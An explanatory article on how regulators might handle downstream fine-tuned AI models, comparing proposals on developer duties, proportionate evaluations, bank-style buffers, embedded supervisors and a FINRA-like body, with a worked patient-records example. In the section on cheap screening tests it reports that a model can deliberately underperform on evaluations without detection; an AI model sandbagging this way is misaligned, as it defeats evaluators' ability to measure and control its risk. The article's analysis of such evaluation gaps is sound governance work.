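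But such a duty could apply to a very large group. When Williams and colleagues wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. During 2023, the number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets them modify models rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000. Compliance costs could drive small firms out of the market or tempt them to ignore the rules. Williams and colleagues also worry about the quality of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one takes expertise that thousands of firms are unlikely to have.

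Legislators could instead require the original developer to limit the risk from modification. The developer could check who its customers are, monitor what they do with the model, and forbid risky changes in its licence. It could also test how dangerous a customer's version might become and leave a margin for that in its safety case. This approach would keep the number of regulated companies small, and many laboratories already do some of these things.

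However, a laboratory that is responsible for its customers' changes may forbid changes or keep customers' data longer than they would like. The rule also encourages regulatory arbitrage, since a laboratory barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on them. Most of these controls are impractical for open-weight models, because the laboratory can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

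The lightest option is to rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. Liability can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and it applies only when someone suffers harm. But an injured patient would have to show that the developer was careless, and the developer has most of the evidence. Guidance is quicker to introduce than a law and lets officials try out a requirement first. Williams and colleagues doubt that thousands of small firms would follow voluntary guidance. The history of US guidance on bank models suggests that some cautious firms might instead treat it as law.

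Williams and colleagues would combine these options. They want guidance now, and they want any law on original developers to require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would add duties for downstream developers only if modified models caused enough harm despite the other measures.

### A test that depends on what the firm knows

If that happened, Williams and colleagues would use three questions to pick out the few downstream developers that matter:

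- Is the original model already regulated?
- Has the downstream developer knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards?
- Does the developer have any other reason to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk?

The duties would apply only if the original model is regulated and the answer to at least one of the other questions is yes. The developer would then have to register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have dealt with it, for example by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

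Since the last question is vague, regulators could list warning signs: the laboratory warned against the change, the model became much better at tasks in a dangerous field, or the change took a lot of compute. In a longer version of their article, Williams and colleagues suggest that the compute threshold might start as high as 10% of the one for original developers, which would be 10²⁴ operations under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. They would also allow an exemption if the laboratory had shown that its model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

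This test rightly ignores the firm's size, but it gives firms a reason not to check their safeguards. A firm that fine-tunes on harmless data and never checks stays out of scope, because it has not knowingly changed the safeguards and has no reason to think anything is wrong, while a firm that checks and finds damage comes into scope. To avoid this, a regulator would have to require the check. That could be cheap if laboratories supplied tests for modified versions of their models, as Williams and colleagues recommend in their proposed guidance.

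### Generic drugs and aircraft parts

Regulators in other industries already deal with changes to approved products. The US Food and Drug Administration requires the maker of a generic drug to show that it is equivalent to the original, including that it has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and UK, the manufacturer of a licensed drug only has to notify the regulator of a minor change but needs approval for a major one. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer might similarly have to show that its model still meets the original's safety benchmarks.

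A firm that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must test how the wingtips affect the performance and safety of the whole aircraft. Minor changes have lighter requirements, and a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate.

Aviation seems a closer parallel than generic drugs. A generic has to match the original drug, whereas a firm that modifies an aircraft or fine-tunes a model changes it deliberately and has to show that the rest still works. But a regulator has already certified the original aircraft. The EU, California and New York don't certify general-purpose models before release, so a downstream developer usually starts from the laboratory's own account of its tests.

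### How much testing is proportionate

Someone has to decide how much testing is enough, whoever does it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies the EU's legal principle of proportionality to this problem. The article, published in *Science*, grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. Both lead authors work there but wrote in a personal capacity. The article focuses on providers of the most advanced models, but much of its method would work for smaller firms too.

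An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions and relate to a specific way the model could cause harm. It should be neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that none does. It must also be a valid and reliable measurement.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides as much information with less burden. The burden includes staff time, computing, and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

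An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what it reveals. The right balance depends on how risky the model appears to be, how certain that risk estimate is, and how much the provider can manage.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of burden against information. Each evaluation method forms a curve, because an evaluator can usually learn more by running more tasks or giving the model better tools. The table shows four invented evaluations of whether a model can break into computer systems. For simplicity, it measures information as the chance of detecting a dangerous ability that the model has.

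| Evaluation | Burden | Chance of detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short quiz | 2 staff days | 50% |
| Outdated practical test | 10 staff days | 45% |
| Simulated network | 15 staff days | 80% |
| Full exercise with outside experts | 100 staff days | 90% |

If the minimum is 40%, all four tests meet it. The regulator can drop the outdated test, because the quiz provides more information for a fifth of the work. Each of the other three provides the most information possible for the work it takes, so the regulator has to weigh extra information against extra work. The simulated network adds 30 percentage points over the quiz and takes 13 more days. The full exercise adds only another 10 points and takes a further 85 days, which may be worthwhile for a laboratory releasing a new model but not for a firm that has slightly changed an old one.

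Real evaluations are harder to compare because one may be more realistic and another more reliable. Mougan and colleagues accept that choosing between them will take judgement. They also say researchers still have to work out how much information is enough and when two evaluations are equally effective.

### From a cheap screen to a costly test

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails simple tasks is unlikely to succeed at real ones, so the evaluator may be able to stop there. If the model passes or the result is unclear, the evaluator moves on to more realistic tasks, with more time and better tools, until the risk estimate is reliable enough.

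Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three methods:

- **HonestCyberEval** shows the model the relevant section of code, in which researchers have planted a flaw. It is cheap to run. Success is only weak evidence of danger because the model gets so much help, but failure is informative.
- **BountyBench** is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. It can show where a model gets stuck, but the evaluator has to set up several systems.
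- **CyberGym** tests the whole process on a larger and more varied set of flaws. Its results are statistically the strongest, and it appears to be the most expensive.

Each of these three can be the least burdensome way to get a certain level of information, so none makes the others unnecessary. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and ask for the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

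This approach assumes that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. But a model can sometimes underperform deliberately without being detected, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, and one that did so on the cheap test might never be given the harder ones. Cheap tests also rule out fewer models as abilities improve. If a laboratory has already found that its model can exploit unknown flaws, a firm that adapts the model learns little by confirming that it still can, and needs to know instead how its own changes have affected the model.

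### A 40-person firm and its patient records

Suppose a firm with 40 employees downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 200,000 patient records with the names removed. Hospitals will use it to summarise patients' histories and answer staff questions about them. The original model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the fine-tuning took 10²². The laboratory that trained the original model has published evaluations of that model's dangerous abilities and safeguards.

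| Evaluation | What the firm should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Inherit the result | Patient records are unlikely to teach either |
| Refusing harmful requests | Repeat | Even harmless training data can weaken refusals |
| Resisting instructions hidden in documents | Repeat, using medical records | Both the model and the documents have changed |
| General reading and reasoning | Repeat a sample | New training can damage existing skills |
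| Missing or invented facts in summaries | Create a new test | The laboratory did not test this use |
| Revealing records used in training | Create a new test | The laboratory never had these records |
| Differences in accuracy between groups of patients | Create a new test | They depend on the firm's data and users |

The firm can rely on the laboratory's result only if it starts from the version of the model that the laboratory tested. The laboratory must also have tested the model's abilities with the safeguards removed, since otherwise a good result may show only that the model refused to help. Finally, the firm's changes must stay within the limits that the laboratory considered. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer might meet its duties by staying within the original safety case. If the firm also trained the model on virology papers, it should repeat the biological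 tests.

The firm's version adds little to the risk of misuse by outsiders, because they can download the original model's public weights and remove its safeguards themselves. Refusals still matter inside the hospital, where someone might ask the tool for help poisoning a patient.

To check them, the firm can send the same 500 harmful requests to both versions. Suppose the original complies with 10. If the firm's version complies with 12, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a simple estimate with 95% confidence puts the true increase at no more than about 2 percentage points. If it complies with 60, the fine-tuning has clearly weakened the safeguards. The firm can run this comparison on its own computers because it has the weights.

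The new tests will probably take longer. A clinician has to compare summaries with the full records, and at 15 minutes each, 300 summaries would take 75 hours. The firm could test whether the model reveals its training data by adding invented patients to the data and then trying to make the model repeat their details. The firm should spend most of its testing budget on these tests, because nobody else is likely to do them and the tool's most likely failures are medical.

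Starting with cheap tests could keep down the cost of checking the safeguards. Suppose the automatic comparison takes one day, a manual search for weaknesses takes 10, and an outside review takes 60. If 80% of firms can stop after the comparison and another 10% after the manual search, the average burden is:

1 + (20% × 10) + (10% × 60) = 9 days

Doing everything would take 71 days, about 0.8% of the annual working time of a 40-person firm and 0.008% of a 4,000-person laboratory's. Mougan and colleagues would take this difference into account. It is a good reason to let the firm use the laboratory's tests or share an outside review with similar firms, but not to skip the one-day comparison, since weak safeguards are no less dangerous in a small firm's product.

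Under the test proposed by Williams and colleagues, this firm would normally have no duties, because it did not mean to change the safeguards and used only 1% of the 10²⁴ operations that might count as a warning sign. But suppose the original model refuses to discuss overdoses, and the firm trains it to answer because hospital staff need the information. The firm has knowingly changed a safeguard, though for a good reason. If the change is significant, the firm would have to register and justify it, perhaps by limiting access to clinical staff.

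### Buffers made of precautions

Some proposals for AI borrow directly from bank regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes safety buffers for AI systems that laboratories use internally. The buffers would grow with risk, as a bank's capital requirement does. They consist mainly of precautions, such as isolating a model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment and requiring more independent audits.

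Mehta would base the buffers on three measures. The first, effective compute-at-risk, multiplies a model's effective training compute *C* by two factors between 0 and 1:

Effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*A* reflects how freely the model can act, and *R* reflects how many other systems and users it can affect. The second measure counts hours of red-teaming, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Mehta's provisional weights for access range from 0.2 for testers who can only send prompts to 1 for those with full access to the model's internals. If an employee has an independence weight of 0.3 (an invented figure), 100 hours of testing with full access count as 30, while 100 hours by a fully independent tester who can only send prompts count as 20. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

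Mehta expects laboratories to game these measures, as banks gamed risk weights, and would make them publish a second figure based on standard factors.

Mehta's proposal would require only minimal paperwork from small and open-source projects. Mehta also recommends grants, free compliance tools and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under lighter rules), because high compliance costs could protect large laboratories from competition. But the proposal doesn't cover products that firms release to customers, so it offers no guidance on what the patient-records firm should test.

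### Supervisors inside the laboratory

Bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites them as a precedent for embedded evaluators, who would have much the same access to a laboratory as its employees. In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with them by November.

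*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) objects that these evaluators lack what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately stop the bank from doing something. The paper proposes paying evaluators from a fund shared by the laboratories and letting them halt certain actions, such as a very large training run. It acknowledges that powers are useless if nobody uses them. Switzerland's regulator, for example, had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

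Embedded supervisors would do little for adapted models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that such a supervisor has nowhere to work when anyone can download a model and run it. They want every organisation that uses AI in its decisions to record who acted on the output, who could have overruled it and what happened. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. A 40-person firm could probably manage this, but it could not use the records to find out in advance whether its tool leaves allergies out of summaries.

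### An industry body under government supervision

American stockbrokers must belong to FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Laboratories would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would exempt models that are not at the frontier, such as those from startups and universities. Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that within days the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA.

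Thomas (2026) had made a similar proposal in April, in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas expected perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. He argued that compliance costs would not keep out new competitors, because they already have to spend billions on compute. That argument is persuasive for new laboratories but not for firms that adapt a finished model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that startups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than large laboratories with lawyers and security teams would.

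*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) proposes that some of these smaller firms, those that deploy open-weight models, follow rules set by the government supervisor without joining the industry body or voting on its rules. The supervisor could test foreign open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those that pass. A company could deploy a foreign model only if it was on the registry, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous capabilities.

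Of these proposals, this one would help small firms most, because one public test could replace separate tests by every firm that uses the model. But the attestation needs to be clearer about whether it covers the firm's intentions or the effects of its changes. If it covers only intentions, the patient-records firm could sign it without testing anything, even if its training had made the model worse at refusing harmful requests. To attest to the effects, the firm would have to compare its version with the original first. This stricter meaning would be better, provided the supervisor gave firms the tests to use.

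### Stress tests

Mehta also proposes exercises for AI laboratories, similar to banks' stress tests, with scenarios such as an insider trying to steal data or an attack on the training process. The organisers would measure how quickly people noticed and contained the problem, which an ordinary benchmark can't show.

Supervisors put many banks through the same stress-test scenario to find shared weaknesses, and change the scenario from year to year so that banks can't prepare for one particular test. Small AI firms could benefit from similar tests run by an outside body. If 200 firms have adapted the same open-weight model, that body could try a new kind of attack on a sample of their products and warn all 200 if it worked. Mehta would look for failures shared between laboratories, but not for those shared between firms that adapt the laboratories' models.

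### Small firms with powerful models

Most of these proposals exempt small firms or leave them out, even though a small firm can use one of the most capable models available.

Mehta's formula suggests a partial defence of this. Suppose a laboratory and the patient-records firm use equally capable models that can act equally freely (*A* = 0.5), but the laboratory's model reaches far more people:

- Laboratory: 5 × 10²⁵ × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2 × 10²⁵
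- Firm: 5 × 10²⁵ × 0.5 × 0.001 = 2.5 × 10²²

The laboratory's figure is 800 times as high. Mehta did not design the formula for downstream developers, and the factors here are invented, but the difference makes sense for accidents. Mistakes by the firm's model would affect a few hospitals, whereas a fault in the laboratory's model could affect users everywhere.

Reach is a much worse guide to deliberate misuse. A firm with one customer could still do great harm if it removed a model's safeguards and that customer wanted to build a weapon. Mehta would set a minimum value of *R* for highly capable models, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Williams and colleagues ask whether the firm changed the safeguards, which is a more useful question here. A small firm can reasonably do less testing for failures that would spread across the economy, but it should still check its safeguards.

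### No common unit

Supervisors can express a bank's capital and loans in the same currency, add them up and compare banks. AI evaluations have no common unit, so a good score for cyber risk doesn't cancel out a bad one for biological risk, and it is unclear how many hours of red-teaming would be equivalent to either score. Mehta accepts that there is no balance sheet to audit, that markets don't continually price a laboratory's risk, and that no equivalent of a central bank could step in after a failure.

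A more basic difference is also that capital absorbs losses even when a bank has misjudged its risks, while an evaluation that misses a danger gives no protection against it. Mehta's precautions are closer to capital in this respect, since isolating a model from networks can limit the damage from a fault that nobody has found.

Bank risk weights are estimates too, so bank capital is less exact than it looks. But regulators have had decades to compare those estimates with actual losses. Mehta's measures have no such record, and multiplying uncertain factors could make them seem more precise than they are. Mehta treats them as measures to test in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

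The lack of a common unit matters less for adapted models. The patient-records firm can give the original model and its own version the same requests and see whether its own complies with more of the harmful ones. It can do this without expressing the original model's safety as a single number or comparing itself with a laboratory. Banks make a similar comparison when they benchmark one credit-scoring model against another, so model validation is a better guide for this firm than capital requirements.
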